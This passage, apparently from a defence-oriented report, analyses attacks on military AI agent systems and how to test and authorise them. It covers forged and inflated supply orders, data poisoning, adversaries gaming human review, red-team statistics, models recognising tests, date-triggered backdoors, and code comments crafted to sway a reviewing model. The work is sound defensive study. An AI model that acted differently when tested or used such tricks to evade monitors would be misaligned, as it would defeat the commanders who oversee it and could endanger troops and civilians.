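A forged order can do damage much faster. If the adversary sends an order in the supply planner's name that cancels one day's deliveries to all three units, each unit would use up its reserves at the full 100 tonnes a day and have nothing left after 24 hours.

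However, this attack is hard to miss, because drivers ask why they aren't leaving and the units ask where their trucks are. If the headquarters reinstates the order and the trucks arrive six hours late, each unit has used a quarter of its reserve, a total of 75 tonnes across the units. The inflated forecast takes only 30 tonnes a day from the other two units, but after two and a half days they have also lost 75 tonnes. A slow attack that nobody notices can therefore do more damage than a sudden one that staff correct the same morning.

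The comparison changes if timing matters more than tonnage. A unit due to attack at dawn may have no use for ammunition that arrives at noon. An adversary who knows the plan would time the disruption for that morning, and might also jam the unit's radio to delay its complaint.

The two attacks also require different defences. A signature check would stop the forged cancellation but not the inflated forecast, which the genuine planner signs. Staff have to compare what the first unit asked for with what it used to catch the inflated forecast. A physical count would show the unit's stock growing by 30 tonnes a day, provided the count doesn't come from the same records as the forecast.

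The fixed delivery of 100 tonnes to each unit works as a fallback in both cases as long as the units' needs stay close to last month's, which they would not in a fast advance.

### Missed threats and false alarms

Follow-up checks tend to expose false alarms. For example, a patrol reaches the northern bridge, finds no armour and reports back. When the threat assessor misses a real threat, no one is sent to check, so nothing contradicts the assessment until the attack begins. Records of past incidents will therefore tend to undercount missed threats, and an adversary who suppresses warnings may go unnoticed for longer than one who plants false ones.

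Many false alarms can also cause missed threats. Suppose the threat assessor makes 1,000 assessments a month, of which 20 concern real threats. It catches 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms, and staff spend two hours on each false alarm, or 98 hours a month. An adversary then plants enough misleading reports to double the number of false alarms. Staff run short of time, so they set the system to warn them only when it has stronger evidence. False alarms drop to 20 a month, but the system now misses eight real threats, six more than before, even though the adversary didn't alter any reports about them.

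The assessor should measure the harm from false alarms and missed warnings in the same units, such as hours lost or troops exposed, and record who may change the warning threshold. Changes made in response to a sudden rise in false alarms need particular care, because an adversary may be trying to provoke that change.

### Losing confidence in sound outputs

Once staff discover an attack, they may distrust everything the system produces. If they switch it off when 2% of its outputs are corrupted, they also lose the 98% that are sound. Checking every output by hand may not be possible either, since 200 outputs a day at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours of work daily.

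If every output has a source label recording what it depends on, staff can set aside whatever came from the false post and keep using the rest. Without these labels, they can't tell which outputs are affected and must trust either all of them or none.

The loss of trust can spread beyond the unit. After the CNN story, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for inspector general investigations. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they warned in their letter that spurious outputs could undermine confidence in American intelligence among the public and international partners. A partner force that doubts the headquarters' threat reports may wait for its own confirmation before releasing trucks, even when the reports are right.

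As Conti argued, even a suspicion of poisoning can have this effect. Staff could refute a false claim of poisoning only if they had good records of the system's data and models.

### Civilian harm

The senators' letter also cited a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that about 175 to 180 people died, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Admiral Brad Cooper said that American forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans had approved the strike.

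Early findings suggest that the mistake came from old data. According to CNN, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site although it had become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying it as a school. Whether an AI tool contributed to the mistake was still under inquiry, and Gulf News reports that the senators' material doesn't independently establish that one did.

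Minab is relevant to assessing targeting agents even if AI turns out to have played no part. Software processes an outdated record the same way as one that an adversary has falsified, and the people who gave approval did not catch the outdated one. An adversary who could change "school" to "barracks" in such a database would have a reasonable chance of causing the same result. The Decoder cites Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, as saying that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

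Supply agents can harm civilians too, although less directly. A false forecast might divert trucks bringing water to displaced people, or a corrupted route plan might send fuel tankers through a crowded market. The assessor's list of affected people should therefore include civilians as well as the units that receive the supplies.

### Escalation

If American personnel had boarded the Chinese ship, the United States could have withdrawn them within hours and apologised. But an action against another state is reversible only if that state also treats it as a mistake. China's leaders would have seen an armed boarding during a war and might not have believed that a chatbot had caused it. Perfil notes that too little is public to judge whether the operation would have led to a clash.

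A country that wanted to draw the United States and China into a confrontation could exploit this uncertainty by planting evidence about a third party's ship and letting the two react to each other. This hypothetical would require a believable cargo and a commander willing to act quickly. Still, it suggests that the assessor should treat any decision affecting a nuclear-armed state separately, however small the action.

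### What the public record contains

The accounts of the ship and of Minab describe mistakes, and neither confirms that an adversary spoofed or poisoned a military agent system. The satellite-navigation interference during the same war misled human crews. None of these cases can be used to estimate how often spoofing or poisoning of military agent systems happens or succeeds.

There is better evidence that adversaries intend to attack military AI. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe how the People's Liberation Army teaches troops to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's AI, change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and swamp battlefield computers with noise. Commanders also drill their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong. Because this is an account of training, it shows that China wants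 these capabilities but not that China has used them successfully.

The record of mistakes is also likely to be incomplete. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, and the senators asked investigators to look for other serious, undisclosed failures. Investigators who find a false output should also ask who could have influenced the material it was based on, because they could otherwise record a successful deception as a hallucination.

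### Whether people catch wrong advice

Human review is the last protection in most of these examples, and in the ship case it only just worked. Research on AI users gives reason to doubt that it works reliably. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

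A Princeton paper from February studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Defense One reports that sycophancy gave people false confidence and isolated them within their existing views. An analyst who asks whether a cargo could be nuclear may therefore get support for the suspicion instead of a test of it. Nothing public indicates that this happened with the Chinese ship.

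Neither finding gives the share of false reports that a trained officer would miss near a deadline, so an assessor can't use their figures in an estimate for the headquarters. Still, the findings make it unsafe to assume that a reviewer catches nearly everything.

Accounts from soldiers and officials point the same way, but they are anecdotes. GZERO Media (2026) relays journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. In Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several of CNN's sources say younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. Some officials also described pressure to produce intelligence faster.

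The time available for checking limits how many false requests an officer can catch. Suppose an officer gets 120 requests in a 12-hour shift and needs 20 minutes to trace each one back to its sources. The officer can trace at most 36 of them and has no time to do more than glance at the other 84. Suppose also that the officer catches 90% of false requests when tracing them and 10% when only glancing at the screen. If the officer chose the 36 at random, the overall catch rate would be about 34%, even assuming that the glances take no time.

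The officer would do far better by tracing every request that could lead to deaths or could not be undone, as long as there were no more than 36. The catch rate for these requests would be 90%, and the headquarters would accept more mistakes on the rest. Someone would have to rank the decisions before the approval rules could enforce this, if they can enforce it at all. An adversary would then have a reason to make a harmful request look routine.

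### Whether faster analysis is still worth it

Supporters of military AI can answer that people also die when analysis is slow. A warning is useless if an analyst finds it six hours after the attack, and an opponent with faster software could act first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "AI Acceleration Strategy" of January 2026 aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to advanced models at every classification level. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the official reason is that AI can speed up battlefield decisions, such as which targets to strike and where to move forces.

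Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, considers AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. He expects "AI co-workers" on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a trial in which Marines used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence on ships of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit during training exercises in the Pacific. Because the trial took place during exercises, it could show whether the tool saved time but not how well it would work against an enemy trying to mislead it.

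The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that recent frontier models are less likely than older chatbots to invent results, though they can still be wrong. This reduces the risk from hallucination but doesn't protect against a falsified manifest.

The net benefit of AI agents depends on the harm done by the remaining errors, as well as on speed and accuracy. Suppose a headquarters faces 100 real threats in a month. Its staff identify 60 in time on their own and 85 with the agents' help. The agents also produce six false reports that would each lead to a serious action, and reviewers stop five of them. The headquarters therefore gains 25 timely warnings but takes one serious action in error.

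The exchange is clearly a good one if the wrong action is a wasted truck journey, but mistakenly boarding a Chinese ship might outweigh the 25 warnings and many more. On these figures, the headquarters should use the agents' speed for actions it can reverse, which would include most supply decisions, and accept some delay for actions it can't.

An adversary can worsen this trade-off by planting material. If that raises the number of false reports from six to 30 a month, and reviewers still stop five out of six, five wrong actions get through. The agents then remain worthwhile only if each wrong action does less harm than five missed threats, instead of 25. The reviewers might also stop a smaller share, because they would have five times as many false reports to find and the adversary would have written them to pass review.

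## Testing the system under attack

A headquarters can't know how many false reports its agents will accept, or how many its reviewers will stop, until someone tries to get some through. The safest place to try is a copy of the system with the same agents and permissions but an order tool that moves no real trucks.

### The order of the tests

The tester begins by writing down which outcomes to protect, for example that a false report never causes trucks to move, or that information about delivery routes never reaches a partner force. For each outcome, the tester also defines what counts as a successful attack, such as "a truck order based on the false report reaches the officer's screen". This definition needs to be set before the test, because a tester who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any system look safe.

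The tester then specifies the adversary's access. The threat statement for the headquarters allows an adversary one public channel and one week. The tester adds how many posts the adversary may send, whether they can watch the trucks, and what they know about the defences. It is prudent to assume that the adversary has read the design, since designs leak. The tester needs a separate set of runs for an adversary who controls one of the agents, because averaging the results for both adversaries would not show how the system performs against either one.

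Testers next measure the system's normal performance. If the supply planner produces a usable plan for 184 of 200 ordinary requests (92%), they can tell that 75% during an attack is a drop. These runs also show how often trucks move in error when no one is attacking.

The tester attacks only after this, starting with one agent at a time. Suppose the false post makes the report reader drop the source in 50% of its tests, and the threat assessor, supply planner and checker fail their own tests 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together in about 17% of runs. If the tester then attacks the joined system and false orders appear in 60% of runs, a likely reason is that each agent now receives the previous agent's confident mistake, which is more convincing than the original post. Repeating the runs with the interaction removed shows which connection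 raised the failure rate.

The last tests cover detection and recovery. Staff should know that an exercise may take place but not when. After they have found the attack and cleaned up, the tester asks the system the original question again. If the threat assessor still predicts armour at the northern bridge, a copy of the false note remains somewhere in the system.

### Five measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, but an attempt can be a message, an agent or a whole run. Suppose an adversary sends ten messages in each of 100 runs. The agents accept 90 of the 1,000 messages, and 60 runs end in a false order. The success rate is 9% per message and 60% per run, and a commander needs the rate per run. Because the rate depends on the unit, Yang and colleagues recommend including the unit in the metric's name.

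The tester measures the share of genuine requests the system completes correctly as well as the attack success rate, because a supply planner that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Suppose a new defence lowers this share from 92% to 88% when there is no attack, and an attack lowers it further to 70%. The headquarters loses the first four points every day, whether or not it is attacked.

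The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On a day with 1,000 messages, two of them malicious, it raises about 20 false alarms and two true ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. A test set in which half the messages are malicious would hide this problem.

The average time to detection leaves out attacks that staff missed. If trucks leave four hours after a false sighting, a better measure is the share of all attacks that staff detect within four hours.

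Harm before containment is the total damage an attack does before it is stopped, measured in tonnes lost, hours lost or troops exposed. It keeps growing after detection because staff still have to cancel the affected orders. Averages can mislead here too. A system that loses nothing in 99 runs and 1,000 tonnes in one has an average loss of 10 tonnes, although no run lost that amount.

### What 44 published evaluations measured

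Few published evaluations would give a headquarters these figures. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Forty-two tested an attack or failure, and 16 of those also tested a defence. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate of their own, but they counted different events, so their rates can't be compared with one another.

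The audit's most important finding is that the works often lacked the comparison their question needed. Twenty-one works studied effects that a single agent might also have shown, but only six of them ran the attack on a single agent. Thirty-six works (some belong to both groups) studied effects that need a group, such as a manipulated vote, but only 12 of them tested what happened when one relation within the group changed. Of all 44 works, 39 had some kind of control, in that they compared at least two conditions, but the control was often for another question, such as whether a defence helped.

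Of the twenty works that recorded the full course of each run, only Agent-BOM reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. A log can show that a post arrived, an agent saved a note and another agent drafted an order, without establishing that the order depended on the note. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing a dependency graph, then testing it by replaying the run with controlled changes.

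The tested systems were also simpler than a coalition headquarters. Membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and in the other two, agents could create new agents only within limits and under a single administrator. So there is hardly any evidence on what happens when a partner's agent joins during an operation, or on whether staff manage to remove it afterwards. Ten works used games of deception or negotiation. Only 18 stated exactly how many agents took part, which makes the rest hard to repeat.

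An evaluation without the right comparison still shows that an attack succeeded under the conditions tested, which can help testers choose which attacks to try.

### What 300 failed attacks show

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians put the upper 95% confidence bound at about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A single success in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

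If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an adversary who makes 200 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ chance, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once. The true rate may well be lower than 1%, but the test can't establish that. To be confident that an adversary with 200 attempts has no more than a 10% chance overall, the tester would need about 5,700 attempts without a success. At ten minutes each, these would take about 40 days on one copy of the system, compared with just over two days for the original 300.

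The attempts also have to be independent. A tester might write 30 false posts and try each ten times. If a post that fails once nearly always fails again, the 300 attempts count as only about 30, and the bound is closer to 10%.

The most serious limitation is that the bound covers only the kinds of attack in the sample, which more runs can't fix. If all 300 attempts used false posts, they provide no evidence about altered messages or planted memory entries. The tester could divide the 300 equally among the three kinds, but each would then have only 100 attempts and a bound of about 3%. The combined bound of 1% applies to an adversary who mixes the three equally, but a real adversary would concentrate on whichever worked best.

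### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise tests

Defences that passed fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them, so NIST wants security evaluations to keep changing as real adversaries do.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Invented unit names, a stopped clock or a burst of suspicious posts in otherwise empty traffic can reveal a test copy. This difference in behaviour doesn't require any attempt to deceive. Developers train models to reject well-known attacks, so a model may treat a textbook example more carefully than an ordinary-looking patrol report. A backdoor can also depend on conditions that occur only in real use, such as the date in the *SilentCall* experiment.

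Whatever the cause, a clean result then describes how the model behaves in tests. If the model recognised 240 of the 300 attempts as tests, only the other 60 provide evidence about real use, and the bound for 60 is about 5%. The tester usually can't tell which attempts the model didn't recognise, or whether there were any.

Replaying a week of real traffic with the attacks mixed in makes it harder for the system to recognise a test. The tester can also run the same attacks twice, once with an obvious sign of testing and once without. If the system resists far better when the sign is present, the earlier results probably overstated its safety. If there is no difference, the system may have ignored the sign, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

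### DARPA's SABER programme

The Pentagon has a programme for testing military AI under realistic attack, though it does not cover the kind of AI used in headquarters. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group with permission to imitate an adversary, for battlefield AI. DARPA wanted one because researchers had mostly demonstrated their attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings, so their results may not carry over to the field.

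*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to potential bidders by the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian (2025), describes two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself across country and the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, the red team tries to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission. The attackers may combine physical tricks such as camouflage with manipulated inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. An attack counts only if it affects the AI, so just cutting the vehicle's radio link would not count.

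Bastian scores the red team with a single number:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the three weights (θ) add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. If the vehicle normally drives at 20 km/h and the attack slows it to 10 km/h, P is 0.5 and R is 2.5. If a better attack slows it to 6 km/h for the same time and cost, P falls to 0.3 and R rises to 3, which is a 20% improvement and meets the programme's target for the third experiment.

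For the drone, the slides give the mission failure rate as the value measured under attack. With that rate in the formula, more effective attacks would lower the score, so the exercise presumably needs the success rate instead.

R measures the attackers, so it can rise when an attack becomes cheaper, even if the vehicle is no slower than before. A headquarters should therefore report R's three parts separately. Including time and cost is still worth copying, because a false post that succeeds 5% of the time and takes a minute to write may be a greater danger than an intrusion that succeeds half the time and takes a year.

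SABER evaluates what Bastian calls discriminative AI, which recognises or classifies things in sensor data. Its results will therefore apply more to the drones that send pictures to the headquarters than to agents that write to one another. The work seems to be at an early stage. A notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists another of about $4.7 million on the same day, without naming the winner. If the 24 months started with these awards, the programme will run until early 2028. No exercise results appear to be public, and DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, still describes the operational security risks of such systems as largely unknown.

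### Pentagon and British testing rules

The Pentagon relies on written guidance for everyday purchases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) takes a hypothetical targeting program through the Software Acquisition Pathway, one of the department's procedures for buying software, and checks whether the rules tell its managers how to test the AI. The rules do this only when managers also use the Test and Evaluation Strategy Framework and related guidance from CDAO. These additional documents cover measures specific to AI and the conditions in which a system will operate, which the pathway's own testing guidance doesn't fully include. A program office that read only the core rules might therefore plan a weaker test. The study rates what the documents cover and doesn't show whether anyone carried out the tests.

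Even good guidance may include too little about repeating tests. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, non-determinism scored lowest of the nine threat categories. A tester who follows a framework that barely covers non-determinism may run each attack once and record a pass, even though the same attack would have succeeded on the next run.

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in one public directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. Testers must cover the full range of conditions the AI was designed for, including realistic extreme cases, and must show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside that range. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. They must also analyse differences between the test environment and the real one, a requirement that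 would apply to the copied headquarters. However, providing evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as how much of the intended range it covered, is only good practice.

The directive requires security analyses to consider poisoned data and misleading inputs. If an adversary could push the AI outside its intended conditions, the ministry asks for careful thought about whether the AI should "fail safe" or "fail operational". For the supply planner, failing safe might mean drafting no orders until an officer intervenes, while failing operational might mean switching to the fixed 100 tonnes a day for each unit. Failing operational is better if the units are in combat, provided the switch is hard for an adversary to trigger.

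JSP 936 also allows an argument by comparison. If AI takes over route planning from people, its supporters may argue that the risk is no greater than before. This is reasonable for ordinary error, but a fair comparison also has to include attacks. Suppose human planners choose a bad route 5% of the time and the AI does so 4% of the time. The AI passes on those figures, but it fails if deception raises the human rate to 8% and the AI's to 20%.

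The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools are still in development, and it publishes no list of systems that comply. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a page created with the ministry's research laboratory, notes that the directive's second part, which contains the detailed guidance, is not available to the general public. Suppliers do have the Defence AI Centre's newer AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as a guide to the evidence the ministry will expect. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that Britain has no separate procedure for buying software or AI, so it buys AI under assumptions designed for hardware, even though an AI system that tested well can fail after six months in use.

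### Red teams, proofs and trials

A red team can prove that a system is vulnerable with one successful attack, but it can't prove that a system is safe. Its findings also depend on its members' skill, time and access, so a clean report from a weak team is little evidence that the system is safe. NIST recommends competitions that bring in people to attack real models and defences, which widens the range of attacks. A classified headquarters would have to limit these competitions to people with clearances.

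Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input. It suits the headquarters' order tool, which is ordinary software. Engineers could prove that the tool rejects any truck order without a confirmed observation from a non-public source, and the proof would hold even against attacks nobody has thought of. But the proof would not show that the labels are correct. If an agent labels a false observation "confirmed", the tool accepts the order as designed. The language models are too large for a useful proof of this kind, and nobody can write "there is armour at the bridge" as a property of a program.

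Operational trials add real workloads and real users, including tired officers. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in one hour during US Air Force wargames in 2025. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than any commander could check. The figure shows how fast the systems work, but not how many solutions would still be sound if one input report were false.

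Army Cyber Command retrains its agents where necessary during everyday work and gradually gives them more autonomy as they prove themselves, according to MeriTalk. This continuing trial is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but an adversary who had planted a backdoor would wait to trigger it until the agent had more autonomy.

The three methods suit different parts of the problem. Engineers can prove that the simple rules hold, a red team can attack the proof's assumptions, and a trial can show whether officers still work well with the defences switched on. A red team can also attack during a trial, as planned under SABER.

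### An assurance case for the supply planner

The headquarters must now combine these results into one judgement. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, organises this work around explicit claims. Staff collect all the relevant evidence for each claim, from the origin of the training data to security test reports. The resulting structured argument is an assurance case. A short one for the supply planner might look like this.

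| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | An adversary who controls one public channel, and nothing inside the network, has at most a 5% chance in a week of causing a false truck order to reach the officer |
| Argument | The import filter admits at most 20 posts a week from any channel. The order tool rejects orders that rest only on public posts. The imagery analyst describes each picture before it can read other agents' notes |
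| Evidence | A proof of the order tool's rule. 1,200 independent attacks on the joined system, with no false order. 200 pictures described with and without a false note in memory, with no change in the description |
| Assumptions | Software attaches the source labels correctly. There is no other route to the order tool. The adversary's posts resemble those in the tests. No agent or model has changed since |
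| Finding that would defeat it | One false order in the 1,200 attacks, or one description that changes because of the note |

With no successes in 1,200 attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.25% per post. At 20 posts a week, the adversary has at most a 4.9% chance of success, just inside the claim. Without the limit of 20, an adversary could send 200 posts, and the same evidence would show only that the weekly chance is at most about 39%. Limiting attempts takes far fewer resources than running ten times as many tests. A single false order in the tests would raise the weekly bound to about 7.6% and so defeat the claim.

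The test with the pictures covers a case the proof can't, in which an adversary's post influences what the imagery analyst reports. In the false-post attack, the report reader's note led the imagery analyst to report armour. The order tool would accept that report as a non-public observation, although it came from the adversary's post. A red team that knows the rule would try this attack first.

The case doesn't rely on the officer's review, because a hurried officer may miss many false orders. If the review does catch some, that is extra protection. The weakest assumption is the one about the adversary's posts, because it can stop being true without anyone in the headquarters noticing.

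Competent auditors may still disagree about whether such a case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about certification, describes the difficulty of setting objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. Auditors also need to understand both safety and data science. Suppliers may want to hide the internals of their contributions to protect trade secrets. In the headquarters, the hidden part could include the training history of the model that four agents share. Naming in advance the finding that would defeat the case helps reduce disagreement, because the auditors then only have to agree on whether it occurred. The official who grants authority to operate also then knows when to reconsider.

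The case has to be maintained, and the 2025 framework treats this as a separate phase. If the supplier updates the shared model, the last assumption fails and the 1,200 attacks no longer count as evidence. Repeating them at ten minutes each would take 200 hours on one copy of the system, or 20 hours on ten copies. A headquarters that can't repeat them every month could accept updates less often, but it would keep using a model with known flaws that the supplier has already fixed in a newer version.

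## Authorising, monitoring and recovering the system

The assurance case gives a senior official the evidence to decide whether the supply planner may run on a live network. The official must also decide what the planner may do there, who will monitor it, and how the headquarters will plan supply if staff have to switch it off.

### Two official positions

In joint guidance on agents published on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners in four other countries name defence among the sectors where agents already support critical missions, but advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency, until security practices, tests and standards mature.

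Eight weeks later the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, whose main purpose is speed. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the department promised testing, oversight and human authority over targeting. Cameron Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". A system that processes intelligence and proposes targets is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped to write the guidance advising against this kind of system.

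The promise of human authority covers targeting, but it is unclear whether it extends to supply. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes people in "supervisory roles" more generally, but someone can supervise a network of agents without approving each truck order. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of agents. An intelligence security official expressed the same worry, telling Washington Technology that governing every agent would be nearly impossible.

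The agencies' advice also has a weakness, because they wrote it for every sector and did not weigh the harm that slow planning can do in a war. Their guidance includes controls for high-stakes actions, which an organisation that followed the advice would hardly need, so they may expect some readers to go beyond it. A headquarters that uses the supply planner in combat departs from the guidance, and it should record why and which official accepted the risk.

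Neither side has changed its position much since. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the guidance, still limited agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks after a revision on 10 September. Interim advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued on 20 August, took a slightly different approach. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that it tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and then match the controls to the risk. The advice covers agents that act with little or no human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

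The American armed forces are giving AI agents more sensitive work. Military Times' *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (2026) reports that the software company Salesforce received approval for its agents to handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. The company also said an Air Force squadron was using its platform to help manage more than 84,000 vehicles. These are mostly Salesforce's own claims, and much of the work is administrative, but a fleet's maintenance records could be useful to an enemy.

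### Authority to operate

In the US government, a system needs authority to operate before it can run on an official network. An authorising official reads a package that describes the system, its security controls, test results and known weaknesses. The official accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf or refuses authorisation. The approval does not certify that the system's answers will be correct.

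Edwards reported in September that approvals could take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon was reviewing the process. If a supplier updated a model every two months, the version in the original package would be nine updates old after an 18-month approval.

Some offices authorise systems much faster. ExecutiveGov's *Government Leaders Discuss Using AI to Streamline ATO Review* describes a Marine Corps team whose authorising official approves packages within 24 hours. The US intelligence agencies automatically authorise software that meets a minimum set of controls, called the "espresso ATO".

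Even a faster approval is based on the system's state on one day, and agents change afterwards. Their memory can change every hour, so two copies with identical code and weights may give different advice. The official could therefore state in advance which changes require new tests.

| Change after approval | What staff do before relying on the system again |
|---|---|
| New reports or stock figures | Continue normal monitoring |
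| New wording in an agent's instructions | Repeat the ordinary tasks and a sample of attacks |
| New model version | Repeat the model checks and all the attack tests |
| New agent, tool or write permission | Redraw the map and attack every new path |
| New partner force | Revise the rules on who may receive what, then test them |

Under continuous authorisation, the authorising official approves the process for testing and monitoring changes, and a change that passes goes live without a new authorisation package. *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column in The Cipher Brief, argues that agents need this because a fixed version would be obsolete before the Pentagon had paid for it. That is a good argument for routine updates, but a person should still approve new models and new permissions, because an intruder who controlled the testing process could use it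 to approve a malicious update.

Approving an agent's decisions is harder than approving its software. Brian Hermann, who buys cyber defence systems for the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, wants to automate 75–80% of the daily work of cyber defenders. But MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine* reports him saying that the Pentagon doesn't yet know how to be confident that such decisions could be accredited. He also worries that an adversary could poison or hijack the AI.

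### Agents that help to approve software

The Pentagon is testing agents in the approval process itself. Edwards reported in July that a pilot was automating parts of the process, and quoted Stanley as saying that generative AI could do many compliance tasks that now require people to type long documents.

The Army has a related pilot, Project Gatekeeper. In MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*, the Army's acting chief information officer says companies will connect their software to Army-managed testing tools and use commercial AI models to analyse the code. The tools then produce evidence for the approval package, and a government official still makes the final decision.

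This could save months of paperwork, and an AI model may find flaws in old code that a tired reviewer would miss. However, a code scan can't reveal a false entry in shared memory, and it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor in a model's weights. The code might also contain a comment designed to make the reviewing model rate it as safe. Under Gatekeeper, companies supply their own access to commercial models, so the model that reviews an agent could be the one the agent runs on, with the same blind spots. The official should know which model produced the evidence and have some of it checked by other means.

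Officials are also under pressure to approve systems quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers to testing systems and granting them authority to operate were now "operational risks". According to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he created a team that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he ordered monthly reports on how fast AI was being deployed. Delay can do harm in wartime, but if the department measures only speed, an official who refuses an unsafe system will look like an obstacle. The monthly reports should therefore also count failed security tests and suspended systems.

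### Four levels of permission

The headquarters could divide the agents' work into four levels and approve each separately, so that an official doesn't have to either ban the agents or trust them with everything. The limits below are illustrative.

| Level | Agents | Approval | Limits | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All seven | The commander approves each source, and software checks every request | Only the sources each job needs, with a cap on queries | Staff read the most urgent reports themselves |
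| Recommend | Threat assessor, supply planner, checker, coordinator | An officer decides whether to act | Every statement carries its source | Duty staff write the assessment |
| Reserve transport | Supply planner | Automatic within the limits | Ten trucks for two hours, 60 truck-hours a day, no ambulances | Staff book trucks by radio |
| Issue an order | Supply planner drafts, order tool sends | One officer, or two for more than 20 trucks | Fixed fields, and no order based only on public posts | Each unit gets its fixed 100 tonnes a day |

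Even reading needs limits, because combined records can reveal which units are weak, as in Garrett Lee's example.

When an AI system only makes recommendations, a person still makes the decision. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for rating the risk of automated cyber-defence actions, in which the lowest-risk actions often consist of advising a human.

Reserving transport saves time without committing the trucks to a journey. They can wait while an officer checks the request, and the reservation lapses after two hours if nobody confirms it. One false reservation of ten trucks wastes at most 20 truck-hours. Without the daily cap, an adversary could renew it all day and waste 240. Even a small reservation could be serious on the morning of an attack, so the commander should be able to lower the cap or suspend this level. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief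 technology officer for architecture, told ITPro that more research was needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

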